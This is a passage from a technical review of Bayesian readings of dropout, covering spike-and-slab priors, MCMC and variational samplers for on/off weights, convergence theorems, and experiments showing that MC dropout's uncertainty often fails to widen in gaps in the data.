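
Herlau, Mørup and Schmidt (2015), in *Bayesian Dropout*, had already considered the model with one mask per observation and rejected it as an account of dropout. Exact inference in that model determines which weights to drop to explain each observation. They warned that the weights could then fit different quirks of the data under each mask, which is the co-adaptation that dropout is meant to prevent. They also warned that the posterior would concentrate on a few masks, whereas dropout trains weights that must work under all of them.

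They therefore took the failure to learn the masks as the *definition* of dropout: the distribution of the mask given the weights must stay the same after the data arrive. Bayes' rule alone cannot impose such a condition. Herlau and colleagues used a more general method, maximum entropy updating, which picks the distribution closest to the prior in KL divergence among those that satisfy given constraints. If the only constraint is that the data took their observed values, the method reproduces Bayes' rule. Adding the constraint on the masks gives

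posterior(w) ∝ prior(w) × exp(E_z[log p(y | w, z)]).

The logarithm of the right-hand side is the dropout objective with weight decay, so MCMC could sample this distribution directly. For the one-weight model with p = 0.5 and an observation of 2, the distribution is N(0.67, 0.67), and its mean is the weight that dropout training finds. After N observations the variance is 1/(1 + pN), so it shrinks as data accumulate, with each observation counting as a fraction p of a full observation.

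This answers the coupling objection without a spike-and-slab prior, at the cost of leaving ordinary Bayesian inference. The exponential of an averaged log likelihood is not a likelihood, because it does not sum or integrate to one over the possible outputs. Nabarro and colleagues raise this problem for data augmentation, where the total can vary with the input. In the one-weight model the total varies with the weight:

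∫ exp(E_z[log p(y | w, z)]) dy = exp(−p(1 − p)w²/2).

This factor is 1 at w = 0 and 0.61 at w = 2 when p = 0.5. Its logarithm is minus half the variance of the predictions across masks, the term dropout uses to penalise disagreement among thinned networks. Sampling from Herlau and colleagues' posterior keeps dropout's regularisation, but part of what appears to come from the data is that penalty.

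### Does a fixed prior answer the objection about the fixed rate?

The 2019 version of Nalisnick and Smyth's paper claims that the interpretation of dropout noise as a prior withstands Osband's objection, because a prior's drop rate can naturally stay fixed.

The claim is right about the model, because a prior should not change with the data and the posterior under a fixed spike-and-slab prior does narrow. The claim does not hold for MC dropout, which keeps drawing masks from the prior at prediction time. The one-weight example shows the difference when every observation equals 1, the noise variance is 1, p = 0.9 and the slab is a standard normal.

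| Observations | Exact probability that the weight is off | Exact posterior variance | Variance with masks drawn from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.006 | 0.104 | 0.071 |
| 99 | 6 × 10⁻²² | 0.010 | 0.088 |

The last column uses the weight that dropout training finds, and the variance rises with the amount of data, as it did under the variational reading. After 99 observations, a zero weight has almost no probability under the exact posterior, but MC dropout still sets the weight to zero in one pass out of ten.

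Le Folgoc and colleagues also read MC dropout as a switch to a sparse prior, and they call its posterior approximation naive. The approximation puts all its mass on one value of the weights and keeps the prior distribution over masks, whereas a proper variational method would fit each unit's probability of being on.

If each example instead has its own mask, earlier observations carry no information about the mask of a new example, so drawing it from the prior is correct. MC dropout's fixed spread is therefore correct for this model. But this spread is aleatoric uncertainty because, like the term 1/τ, it comes from noise that no amount of data removes. The epistemic uncertainty is the uncertainty about w, which the point estimate discards.

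Reading dropout noise as a prior therefore answers Osband's objection only if one does the inference over shared masks. In MC dropout, the spread of predictions is either epistemic uncertainty that fails to shrink with more data or aleatoric uncertainty, which is not expected to shrink.

### The regression experiments of 2019

*Dropout as a Structured Shrinkage Prior* contains two experiments on seven of the UCI regression sets. One keeps dropout and changes the training objective to tighten the bound. The new objective is the logarithm of the average likelihood over S masks, rather than the average of their log likelihoods. In the example with y = 2 and w = 2, the expected objective rises from −1.92 with one mask to −1.70 with two and −1.52 with ten, and approaches −1.49 as S grows. Training weights each mask's gradient in proportion to the likelihood under that mask.

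A variant called the tail-adaptive method weights the masks by rank. The best of ten masks gets a weight of 0.34 and the worst 0.03, however far apart their likelihoods are. The aim was to make training cover more of the posterior.

On Boston housing, the RMSE was 2.80 for the ordinary bound, 2.45 for importance weighting and 2.37 for the tail-adaptive method. The tail-adaptive method had the lowest error on five of the seven datasets, and importance weighting had the highest log likelihood on five. The table gives the log likelihoods (higher is better), with the figures from Mukhoti and colleagues' 2018 retuned dropout for comparison.

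| Data set | Ordinary bound | Importance weighted | Tail-adaptive | Dropout retuned in 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | −2.39 | −2.35 | −2.35 | −2.40 |
| Concrete strength | −2.94 | −2.89 | −2.94 | −2.93 |
| Energy efficiency | −1.72 | −1.34 | −1.35 | −1.21 |
| Kin8nm (robot arm) | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| Power plant | −2.79 | −2.78 | −2.81 | −2.80 |
| Red wine quality | −0.92 | −1.00 | −0.96 | −0.93 |
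| Yacht hydrodynamics | −1.38 | −1.27 | −1.29 | −1.25 |

Nalisnick, Smyth and their co-author copied the first column from Gal and Ghahramani's updated results instead of rerunning the experiments, so differences in training may account for some of the gains. Retuned dropout with the ordinary objective beats importance weighting on four of the seven data sets and the tail-adaptive method on six.

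The drop rates also limit how much a tighter bound could help. On the energy data, Gal and Ghahramani's procedure had chosen a rate of 0.005. With so little noise, the importance weights of the ten masks were almost all close to 0.1, so the importance-weighted gradient was nearly the same as the ordinary gradient averaged over ten masks. In the one-weight example, the gap at that rate is only 0.006. Raising the rate to 0.5 spread the importance weights out, but training then failed to converge without many more hidden units.

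Lower errors did not always bring better uncertainty estimates. On the power-plant data, importance weighting cut the RMSE from 4.00 to 3.09. With a constant, well-chosen noise level, that reduction alone should have raised the log likelihood by about 0.26, but it rose by about 0.02.

The other experiment tested new priors on small residual networks, in which each layer adds its input to its output, so a layer whose weights all shrink to zero has no effect. Nalisnick, Hernández-Lobato and Smyth gave each layer's whole weight matrix one shared scale. They called this *automatic depth determination* (ADD), because the fit to the data can then determine how many layers are used. They compared it with automatic relevance determination (ARD), which has one scale per unit, and with a combination of the two. They fitted the networks variationally, with an independent Gaussian for each weight and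 a single fitted value for each scale.

The table shows RMSE on two of the data sets and the average rank by RMSE over all seven, where 1 is best. All the networks had two hidden layers, and the first three rows come from earlier papers.

| Method | Boston | Energy | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | 2.80 | 0.47 | 4.4 |
| Probabilistic backpropagation | 2.80 | 0.90 | 5.6 |
| Deep Gaussian process | 2.38 | 0.57 | 3.1 |
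| ARD prior | 2.16 | 0.85 | 3.0 |
| ADD prior | 2.34 | 0.87 | 2.9 |
| ARD and ADD combined | 2.37 | 0.85 | 2.0 |

The combined prior ranked best, though the spread of its ranks overlaps with those of the deep Gaussian process and the two simpler priors. Dropout had the lowest error on the energy data by a wide margin. The table lists only the errors of the mean prediction, so it contains no information about uncertainty.

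Dropout induces none of the three new priors. Their scales follow an inverse-gamma distribution, the fourth row in the table of noises, chosen for its performance on a separate data set. Unlike dropout's switch, such a scale cannot be exactly zero at any usual setting, so these networks shrink units and layers without removing them. The ranks are evidence that shared scales make good priors for small regression problems, but they do not bear on whether a spike-and-slab prior explains dropout's success.

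The 2019 paper reports no MCMC run in its main text, although it states that, because it works with priors, "MCMC can be applied as usual". Both of its algorithms instead optimise a bound, to keep the simplicity of dropout. The paper also notes that even approximate inference is hard for priors of this kind.

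## 2018 to 2026: other ways to infer networks with on/off weights

Nalisnick and colleagues gave MCMC a definite target, the joint posterior of the weights and the switches, but left the sampling to others. Kuo and Mallick's update for a regression coefficient carries over to a unit in a network. Hold all the weights and all the other switches fixed, and let L₁ and L₀ be the likelihoods of the whole data set with the unit on and off. The sampler then switches the unit on with probability

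π L₁ / (π L₁ + (1 − π) L₀),

where π is the prior probability that the unit is on. If the prior comes from dropout noise, π is the keep probability p.

### One switch at a time

One of the two likelihoods is already known from the current network, so each update needs one new pass through the data. A layer of 1,000 units takes about 1,000 passes per sweep, and a chain needs many sweeps. For the MNIST network with two layers of 800 units that Hinton's group trained in 2012, one sweep would take 1,600 × 60,000 = 96 million predictions. The whole dropout run processed 180 million images, counting repeats, so two sweeps would need more predictions than that. Storing the outputs of the lower layers saves part of the work. Using a random subset of the data saves more, but biases the sampler by changing the probabilities.

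Large data sets also make it hard for a sampler to change the switches. Suppose switching a unit off lowers the average log likelihood per image by 0.0001. Over 60,000 images the total drop is 6, and with π = 0.5 the unit stays on with probability 0.998. If the average drop is 0.001, the probability of switching off is about 10⁻²⁶. Another network without this unit might fit just as well, but only after the other weights had adjusted, and a sampler that changes one switch at a time would have to pass through the badly fitting network first. In linear regression the sampler can avoid this by drawing the on/off pattern first and the weights afterwards, as in *Spike-and-Slab Posterior Sampling in High Dimensions* (2025), but this requires a formula that neural networks lack.

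Kong, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Masked Bayesian Neural Networks*, reduced the computation needed for the updates by proposing several flips at once, which the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm accepts or rejects together. A good proposal would favour flips that raise the posterior, but scoring every possible flip would again take one pass per unit, so they score units with a single gradient. A "death" move switches off a few units, preferring those whose mask entries have a small effect on the log posterior, as measured by the gradient. A "birth" move switches on a few units chosen with equal probability, because the data provide no information about the weights of a unit that is off. Between these moves, an ordinary sampler updates the weights. Kong and colleagues also tried using the gradient to predict how much each flip would change the posterior, but found the prediction inaccurate,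 partly because networks are not smooth enough.

They used networks with two layers of 1,000 units on four of the UCI regression sets. On Boston housing, the sampled masks gave an RMSE of 2.90, and their 95% intervals covered 93% of the test values. The same network without masks gave 3.41 and 91%, and a variational method that shrinks whole units gave 3.08 and 75%. A network with a million weights is very large for some 450 training examples, so a prior that removes units could remove many of them.

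Kong and colleagues also compared their method with dropout on an 18-layer image network (ResNet18), using five sampled networks per method. On CIFAR-10, the masked network reached 93.2% accuracy and a negative log likelihood of 0.220 (lower is better), compared with 91.8% and 0.525 for a version of MC dropout that also removes units. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the masked network reached 73.7% accuracy and the dropout version 67.9%. The masked network kept 3.5% of its parameters on CIFAR-10, and the dropout version kept 41%.

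Learned masks are only one possible reason for the gap. The masked method also samples different weights for each of its five networks, while MC dropout uses the same weights for all five. An ensemble of separately trained networks with units removed reached 92.6% and 73.5%, much closer to the masked network than to dropout, without a posterior over masks. Five is also a small number of masks for MC dropout. At this size, the weight sampler was stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which adds noise to gradient steps on random subsets of the data and so only approximates the posterior.

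### Gradients and switches

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the standard exact sampler for neural networks, moves all the weights together. It treats the current weights as the position of a particle, gives the particle a random velocity, and uses the gradient of the log posterior to bend its path towards more probable weights. HMC can't move a switch this way, because a switch has only two positions, with no continuous path or gradient between them. Putting the spike, a point mass at zero, directly on the weight doesn't help. A point mass has no density to differentiate, and a path that crosses zero spends no time there, so the samples would never contain an exact zero.

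Summing over the switches would leave a smooth function of the weights, which HMC could sample. But with 1,000 switches, the sum has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms, or about 10³⁰¹. People who use gradient-based samplers therefore change the prior or the switch.

- A continuous shrinkage prior such as the horseshoe replaces the switch with a scale that can come close to zero. HMC applies directly, but the user must choose a threshold below which a weight counts as off.
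- A mixture of a narrow and a wide Gaussian replaces the point mass. Charles Blundell and colleagues used this prior for variational inference in 2015.
- A relaxation, such as the Concrete distribution, lets the switch take values between 0 and 1. The smoother the relaxation, the less the network resembles one whose units are on or off.

The Gaussian mixture can be very accurate. In the one-weight model with an observation of 2, replacing the spike with a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.1 changes the probability that the weight is on from 0.66 to 0.65. But HMC must take steps about as small as the narrowest part of the distribution. With a spike of width 0.01 and a slab of width 1, it needs around a hundred steps to cross the slab, and each step requires computing a gradient over all the data. A narrower spike approximates a true spike-and-slab more closely but makes sampling proportionally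 slower.

### Learned switch probabilities

Variational inference can keep exact zeros, because the user can build them into q. A latent binary Bayesian neural network, the model behind *Explainable Bayesian deep learning through input-skip Latent Binary Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025), has a 0-or-1 variable for each weight and a spike-and-slab prior. In the version that Arnstad, Storvik and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Bayesian Neural Networks via Sticky Piecewise Deterministic Markov Processes*, used as a baseline, q gives every weight three adjustable numbers: a mean, a width, and a probability a that the weight is on. The ELBO charges each switch

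a log(a/π) + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(1 − π)),

which is the KL divergence between the learned probability and the prior one. A weight that helps the fit pays this price to raise a above π, and a weight that only adds noise to the predictions lowers a.

Fixing every a at π makes the penalty zero, and the random switches then work as they do in dropout training. Ordinary dropout also uses one probability for a whole layer, switches all the weights leaving a unit on or off together, and does not fit a width. McClure and colleagues' brain-scan network learned one probability per filter, which is closer to dropout's structure than one per weight.

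In the one-weight model with π = 0.5, a standard normal slab and noise of variance 1, we can work out how good the learned probabilities are. The best q with independent factors for the switch and the effect gives the following probabilities that the weight is on.

| Observation | Exact posterior | Learned by variational inference | Dropout with p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.5 |
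| 2 | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.97 | 0.997 | 0.5 |

The learned probabilities follow the data but are too certain when the weight matters. After an observation of 4, the exact probability that the weight is off is 3%, but q gives 0.3%. The error arises because q treats the switch and the effect as independent. In the exact posterior after an observation of 2, the effect follows N(1, 1/2) if the switch is on and its prior, N(0, 1), if the switch is off. q has to use a single Gaussian for both cases, here N(0.85, 0.57). The resulting weight still has a mean of 0.63 and a variance of 0.56, close to the exact values of 0.66 and 0.55. Dropout training in the same model gives a much less accurate mean of 0.33.

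Training needs a gradient for a, so Arnstad and colleagues let the switches take values between 0 and 1 during training and drew exact zeros and ones afterwards. The trained network therefore differs slightly from the one that makes the predictions.

### Weights that stop at zero

In 2021 a new kind of MCMC removed the need to compare L₁ with L₀. Bierkens, Grazzi and colleagues (2021), in *Sticky PDMP samplers for sparse and local inference problems*, started from the Zig-Zag sampler, in which every weight moves in a straight line at speed 1, either up or down. A weight that moves towards higher posterior density keeps going. One that moves towards lower density reverses at a random time, and sooner where the log posterior falls more steeply. In the sticky version, a weight that reaches zero stops there for a random time and then continues in the same direction. The average stop lasts

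(1 − π) / (π × slab density at zero).

The data do not appear in this formula, because a network whose weight is zero makes the same predictions whether the weight counts as on or off. The data affect how often the moving weight returns to zero. In the one-weight model with π = 0.5, the average stop lasts 1/0.40 = 2.5 time units. After an observation of 2, the moving weight follows N(1, 1/2), whose density at zero is 0.21, so it reaches zero 0.21 times per unit of time spent moving. It therefore rests for 0.52 units for every unit in motion. That is 34% of its time, exactly the posterior probability that the weight is off.

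All the weights can move, stop and restart without a separate likelihood evaluation for each switch. Bierkens and colleagues argued heuristically that the sampler scales better with the number of variables and observations than the Gibbs sampler for variable selection. In a neural network, the next reversal time is hard to find because it requires an upper bound on the reversal rate. Arnstad and colleagues compute this bound numerically from gradients and second derivatives over the full data set. The bound holds if the rate does not switch between convex and concave within a short window, but nobody can verify this condition for a neural network. They found no violations of the bound in their regression runs, but their code checks it only at proposed reversal times.

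They first tested the sampler on linear regressions with 20 variables, where a Gibbs sampler gives a reliable answer, and the two samplers' inclusion probabilities agreed to within sampling error. They then fitted networks with 752 and 5,852 parameters to the Boston data. The table gives RMSE averaged over five splits, with standard errors of about 0.2 to 0.3. NUTS, a version of HMC that sets the path length automatically, is used here to sample a dense network with a Gaussian prior.

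| Method | π | Weights at zero, small network | RMSE | Weights at zero, larger network | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NUTS, no switches | – | none | 2.86 | none | 2.73 |
| Sticky Zig-Zag | 0.3 | 67% | 2.97 | 69% | 2.90 |
| Sticky Zig-Zag | 0.1 | 86% | 3.07 | 89% | 2.99 |
| Variational, learned switches | 0.3 | 86% | 3.27 | 88% | 3.62 |

The spike-and-slab prior improved predictions in Kong and colleagues' much larger networks but not here, where the differences from the dense network are within the noise. The variational method used the same prior as the sticky sampler in the second row, but switched off many more weights and predicted worse. Overly certain switches, as in the one-weight model, and poor optimisation would each explain part of this. Choosing the noise level and starting switch probabilities on held-out training data improved the variational method on the larger network,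 but it still did worse than the sampler.

The share of zeros depends heavily on the prior, which puts 70% of the weights at zero on average when π = 0.3 and 90% when π = 0.1. The larger network's shares stayed close to these values. The data had more influence on the small network fitted to the energy-efficiency set, where the sampler left only 62% of the weights at zero with π = 0.1.

Runs took about 30 minutes for the small networks and up to four and a half hours for the larger ones. On the larger Boston network, four chains agreed but moved so slowly that Arnstad and colleagues do not claim full convergence. Without the switches, the Zig-Zag sampler produced about 20 to 50 times fewer effective samples per gradient than NUTS. But NUTS cannot sample exact zeros, so it cannot replace Zig-Zag for this prior.

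Their largest network had two layers of 256 units, about 269,000 parameters, and classified MNIST digits. A run took about 16 hours on one graphics processor and used random batches of 1,024 images, which made the sampler approximate. They did not expect it to converge. The sticky samplers set 92% to 98% of the weights to zero on this network and on a small convolutional one, and accuracy stayed within 0.8 percentage points of a conventionally trained network. Since π was 0.05 and the run started with many weights at zero, the sparsity is weak evidence about the posterior.

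The same experiment does show one benefit of exact zeros. Some pixels are black in every training image, so the data provide no information about the weights attached to them. With a Gaussian prior, those weights keep their prior spread and add random signals when a test image contains noise. With the spike-and-slab prior, only 5% of those weights were nonzero, and the network performed better on noisy images than the dense Bayesian one, though still worse than the conventionally trained network.

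Arnstad and colleagues did not compare their method with dropout. Their switches act on single weights, which corresponds to DropConnect, and they leave priors that switch off whole units for future work. *Stochastic Gradient Piecewise Deterministic Monte Carlo Samplers* (2024) presents an earlier sampler that uses random subsets of the data and fixed time steps. This avoids the bounds but adds a bias that depends on the step size. The paper tests the sampler on a neural network with one hidden layer.

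### What the theory guarantees

The first guarantee for deep networks with this kind of prior came before a practical sampler. Polson and Ročková (2018), in *Posterior Concentration for Sparse Deep Learning*, asked how quickly the posterior gathers around the true function as data accumulate. They assumed that the observations are a fixed function of d inputs plus Gaussian noise. The function must be bounded and have smoothness s below d, where s is roughly the number of derivatives it has. The network has ReLU units and a depth that grows with the logarithm of the number of observations n. Each weight is either zero or uniform between −1 and 1. Under these conditions, almost all the posterior probability falls on functions whose error is at most of order

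n^(−s/(2s + d)),

up to logarithmic factors. No method can guarantee a faster rate for all such functions.

With s = 2 and d = 4 inputs, the rate is n^(−1/4), so cutting the error by a factor of ten takes 10,000 times as much data. With 20 inputs it takes 10¹² times as much. In the first theorem, the user must know s to choose the width and the number of nonzero weights. The second theorem puts a prior on both, and the posterior reaches the same rate without the user knowing s. The posterior probability of using more units or nonzero weights than the optimal number also tends to zero.

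The theorem describes behavior with very large samples. With s = 2 and d = 4, the bound on the number of nonzero weights contains a constant of about 9.9 million, which is then multiplied by factors for width and depth. The theorem also concerns the exact posterior, and Polson and Ročková gave no algorithm for computing it.

Chérief-Abdellatif (2019), in *Convergence Rates of Variational Inference in Sparse Deep Learning*, extended the guarantee to variational inference. The target is a tempered posterior, in which the likelihood is raised to a power c between 0 and 1, so each observation counts for less than one. The approximating distribution q chooses among on/off patterns with a fixed number of nonzero weights, with learned probabilities, and gives each active weight a uniform distribution on a learned interval. With c = 0.5 and noise of variance 1, the expected squared error of a function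 drawn from q is at most

4 × (squared error of the best network) + 12 r + 8 × (ELBO shortfall) / n.

Here r is roughly the number of nonzero weights times the depth times the logarithm of the width, divided by n. The ELBO shortfall is the expected amount by which the training algorithm falls short of the highest possible ELBO. If the shortfall is small enough, q reaches the same rate as the posterior. Nobody has a general guarantee that it is small, because the ELBO of a network has many local optima.

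Both bounds limit how far the drawn functions lie from the truth, but neither shows whether their spread is right. A q that always drew the same good network would satisfy such a limit with no spread at all. Chérief-Abdellatif's family includes distributions with a single fixed pattern of switches. *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020) goes further by using Polson and Ročková's rate as the first step in a Bernstein–von Mises analysis, which examines whether the posterior becomes approximately normal in large samples.

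Kong and colleagues proved a similar rate for switches on whole units, the structure dropout uses. But their prior penalises wide layers more strongly as n grows, and its slab must have heavy tails, which rules out a Gaussian. Their theorem therefore doesn't cover the prior that dropout noise induces, which has a Gaussian slab and a fixed keep probability.

None of these theorems covers ordinary dropout. Polson and Ročková propose their prior as an alternative to it. They note, as Hinton's group had, that dropout gives all patterns equal weight. Chérief-Abdellatif's result requires that q can concentrate around one good network and that training can choose the patterns that allow this. Dropout's patterns stay random at a fixed rate, so in the one-weight example where every observation equals 1, the expected squared error of a drawn function never falls to zero.

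## 2019 to 2026: does dropout's uncertainty track what the data leave open?

Most people who use MC dropout don't learn switch probabilities or run a sampler. They pick a drop rate, train once and treat the spread of the predictions under random masks as epistemic uncertainty. This is valid only if the spread is wide where training data are missing and narrow where they are plentiful. That depends on which patterns of spread fixed-rate masks can produce and which of those patterns training leads to.

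### Between two clusters of data

Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a limit for the smallest case, a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and masks on those units only:

f(x) = b + Σᵢ zᵢ mᵢ ReLU(uᵢ·x + cᵢ).

Here uᵢ and cᵢ are the incoming weights and the bias of hidden unit i, mᵢ is its outgoing weight and zᵢ its mask entry. Only the mask entries are random, and they are independent, so the variances of the terms add up:

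Var f(x) = p(1 − p) Σᵢ mᵢ² ReLU(uᵢ·x + cᵢ)².

Each squared ReLU is zero on one side of a boundary and a parabola on the other, so it is convex, and a sum of convex functions is convex.

Between any two points, a convex function stays on or below the straight line joining its values there. So if the variance is small at two clusters of data, it is small everywhere between them. For example, a network with two hidden units, ReLU(x + 2) and ReLU(2 − x), outgoing weights of 1 and p = 0.5 has a mean prediction of 2 and a variance of 2 + 0.5x² between x = −2 and x = 2. With data at −1 and 1, the variance is 2.5 at the data and 2 halfway between them, where it should be largest.

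The proof uses only the form of q, so a better optimiser, another prior or a different weight decay cannot remove the limit, which comes from the independence of the masks. An example is the function δ(1 − |x|), which a network can represent with a bias of δ and two units, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x), each with outgoing weight −δ. The function is zero at −1 and 1 for every δ, so data at those two points do not determine δ. If δ has variance 1, the variance of the function is 1 halfway between the points and 0 at the data. The variance is higher in the middle only because the bias and the two weights vary together. If they varied independently with variance 1 each, the variance would be 1 in the middle and 2 at the data.

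A convex variance is not by itself evidence against dropout, since exact Bayesian linear regression also has one. Foong and colleagues therefore checked what exact inference gives for a network. They fitted a network with 50 ReLU units to two clusters of points in a plane, sampled the posterior with HMC, and also computed the Gaussian process that the network approaches as it grows wider. The two gave almost the same result, and both were much less certain between the clusters than at them. MC dropout was as confident between the clusters as at the data, and so was variational inference with an independent Gaussian for each weight, for which Foong and colleagues proved a weaker bound along certain lines.

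They also trained a 50-unit dropout network directly to match a given variance curve with a bulge in it, instead of fitting the network to data. Its best fit was an almost constant variance, too low at the bulge and too high elsewhere.

### What depth allows and what training finds

The limit disappears with a second hidden layer. Foong and colleagues proved that a dropout network with two hidden layers, at any drop rate strictly between 0 and 1, can approximate any continuous mean function g(x) and any continuous non-negative variance function h(x) at the same time, as closely as one likes, on a bounded region.

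In a rough construction, one unit in the second hidden layer has output √(h(x)/(p(1 − p))) and outgoing weight 1, so its mask alone contributes a variance of exactly h(x). The unit also shifts the mean, and a large group of other units corrects this shift. Each of those units has a tiny outgoing weight, so their sum hardly changes from mask to mask. A very wide first layer keeps the second layer's inputs steady in the same way.

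The theorem covers the mean and variance at each input separately, but not the covariance between predictions at different inputs, and it fails if the masks also act on the inputs. Suppose a network has one input, with a drop rate of 0.1. One mask in ten deletes the input, and the network then makes the same prediction at every x. If its mean predictions at two points are 1 and 3, this shared prediction must differ from the mean by at least 1 at one of them, and the two variances add up to at least 0.2 however deep the network is. Gal and Ghahramani's derivation requires masks on the input, so the networks that fit the theory best are the ones whose variances are bounded in this way.

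Training might still not use the flexibility that depth adds. To test this, Foong and colleagues divided the Gaussian process's standard deviation by dropout's at 300 points on the line joining the two clusters, for networks of increasing depth with 50 units per layer. A ratio of 1 means agreement. Between the clusters, dropout's standard deviation was often too small by a factor of about ten, and at the clusters it was somewhat too large. Adding layers did not help. In another test, they started from variational parameters that already gave higher uncertainty between the clusters. Optimising the usual objective removed that increase, so the objective is at least partly responsible for the failure.

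*Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* gives a more optimistic interpretation of the depth theorem. It reports that uncertainty does rise in a gap in the data for deeper networks with 100 units per layer, though not as much as under HMC. However, those networks had an independent Gaussian for each weight with a learned width, a freedom that fixed-rate dropout masks lack.

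Foong and colleagues then measured how much the missing uncertainty hurts active learning, where a model chooses which examples to label next. They used the naval propulsion data from the UCI regression sets, on which a retuned dropout network had done well in 2018 with random training examples. The model started with 5 random examples and added 50 more, one at a time, each time choosing the example with the largest predictive variance. The table gives the final test error (RMSE) for this method and for adding examples at random. The data are scaled so that always predicting zero gives an error near 1.

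| Hidden layers | Gaussian process, chosen | Gaussian process, random | Dropout, chosen | Dropout, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.47 |

Choosing which examples to label by uncertainty cut the Gaussian process's error to about a third. For dropout, it tripled the error with one hidden layer and made little difference with more layers. The data lie in clusters, and dropout missed many of them. The convexity result doesn't fully explain this, because dropout sometimes did pick examples near the middle of the data. Its variance at a cluster did not fall after many examples there had been labelled, so it wasted labels on the same cluster. This is the problem Osband raised about the amount of data.

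### The drop rate, the width and the place of the masks

In the linear network that Verdoja and Kyrki analysed, dropout's variance comes from the drop rate and the network's width rather than from the data. Raising the drop rate from 0.2 to 0.5 raises the variance in the formula from 0.050 to 0.199. Training confirmed the increase, with a measured variance at the higher rate of 0.214 on data with little noise and 0.249 on data with much noise. Width matters about as much. With 5,000 weights instead of 500, the variance at a rate of 0.2 falls to 0.005 on the same data.

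The position of the masks also changes the result. The link between the spread and the size of the output is clearest when dropout sits just before the last linear layer, and nonlinear layers after the last mask can weaken it. Verdoja and Kyrki therefore suggest restricting dropout to the inner layers when outputs vary widely, and note that other groups had found the same by experiment. This is odd on the variational reading, because moving the masks changes which weights have an approximate posterior and which have only a point estimate, and the reason for moving them is that the result looks better.

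In practice, people set the drop rate for accuracy. For the small image network LeNet-5 on CIFAR-10, *Practical Deep Learning with Bayesian Principles* reports that training accuracy was 10.3 percentage points above test accuracy at a drop rate of 0.01, 1.4 points above it at 0.1 and 7.7 points below it at 0.2. The paper uses 0.1 because accuracy and log likelihood were high there and the gap was small. This choice largely determines the spread that a user later reads as epistemic uncertainty, although it was not based on what the network is uncertain about.

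*Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Engineering Design and Health Prognostics* (2023), a tutorial with its own experiments, found that dropout networks gave unstable uncertainty when the number of training passes or parameters changed, as well as when the drop rate did. Across all these changes, the networks had difficulty recognising inputs unlike the training data.

### A gap in the data, 2025

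Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested dropout's uncertainty on a simple regression problem. They drew training inputs from −1.3 to 1.3, leaving a gap between −0.5 and 0.5, and computed the outputs from a sine wave plus a random parabola, with a little noise. The training sets had 15, 50 or 150 points. Their dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 ReLU units and a drop rate of 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and used the HMC sampler NUTS to sample the posterior of a Bayesian network, also with two hidden layers.

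The 95% intervals of the Gaussian process and the sampled network widened in the gap and beyond the ends of the data. Dropout's interval had nearly the same width everywhere, at all three training set sizes. When Djupskås and colleagues raised the noise from a standard deviation of 0.05 to 0.2, dropout's interval widened both inside and outside the gap. In a two-dimensional version with a circular hole in the data, the dropout network had constant variance and large errors inside the hole.

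The convexity proof does not apply to networks with two hidden layers, and the depth theorem implies that some dropout network with enough units could have shown the bulge. Training therefore produced the flat interval, as in the 2019 tests.

Pooling predictions from several networks trained from different random starting points restored the bulge in the gap. The variance of pooled predictions is the average variance within the networks plus the variance of their means. Suppose two networks each have a standard deviation of 0.1 under their masks. Near the data both predict 1, and the pooled variance is 0.01. In the gap one predicts 0.7 and the other 1.3, and the pooled variance is 0.01 + 0.09 = 0.10. The whole increase comes from disagreement between training runs, because the masks contribute 0.01 in both places. In Djupskås and colleagues' plots, the intervals from pooled networks trained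 without dropout came even closer to the shape of the Bayesian intervals.

The experiment is limited by its small networks and by its single search for good settings, after which the drop rate stayed fixed. The sampled network had tanh units and the dropout network had ReLU units, so part of the difference between them could come from the model rather than the inference. Weight decay was the same for 15 points as for 150. By Gal and Ghahramani's formula, this makes the prior variance ten times smaller at 150 points if the noise level is fixed. Fit quality also varied across 100 random starts, with a mean squared error averaging 0.38 (standard deviation 0.16) on data scaled to variance 1. Djupskås and colleagues ask for further experiments before anyone rejects the method.

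The carbon dioxide experiment of 2016, in which the spread grew steadily away from the data, is compatible with this result because it extrapolated past one end of the record, and a convex function can rise towards its ends. With one hidden layer, the output of every active ReLU unit grows in proportion to the distance, so the variance eventually grows with the square of the distance, regardless of where the training data lie. An untrained network would show the same growth. A gap in the middle of the data is a harder test, and dropout's intervals were already too narrow on the solar data of 2016, which had gaps.

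### Sampled posteriors and deep ensembles

A deep ensemble averages the predictions of networks that have the same architecture but are trained separately from different random starting weights. The method began as a heuristic without a Bayesian derivation. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, reports that ensembles nevertheless consistently beat Bayesian neural networks in the benchmarks of 2019 and 2020.

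Those benchmarks scored predictions without measuring how close each method came to the posterior. Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) investigated this in *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* by running HMC on a 20-layer image network. On CIFAR-10 the run needed as much computation as 60 million ordinary passes through the training data, spread over 512 specialised processors. They then compared HMC with methods that need less computation, using two measures: how often a method predicted the same class as HMC, and how far its class probabilities were from HMC's on average (total variation, 0 for identical predictions and at most 1). The last column gives accuracy on images with artificial damage such as blur or noise.

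| Method | Same class as HMC | Total variation | Accuracy | Accuracy, damaged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HMC, one chain against two others | 94.0% | 0.074 | 89.6% | 70.9% |
| Best stochastic-gradient MCMC | 92.7% | 0.099 | 89.6% | 76.4% |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics | 91.5% | 0.110 | 89.3% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 networks | 91.5% | 0.115 | 88.5% | 77.0% |
| Variational, independent Gaussians | 88.8% | 0.136 | 86.5% | 75.4% |
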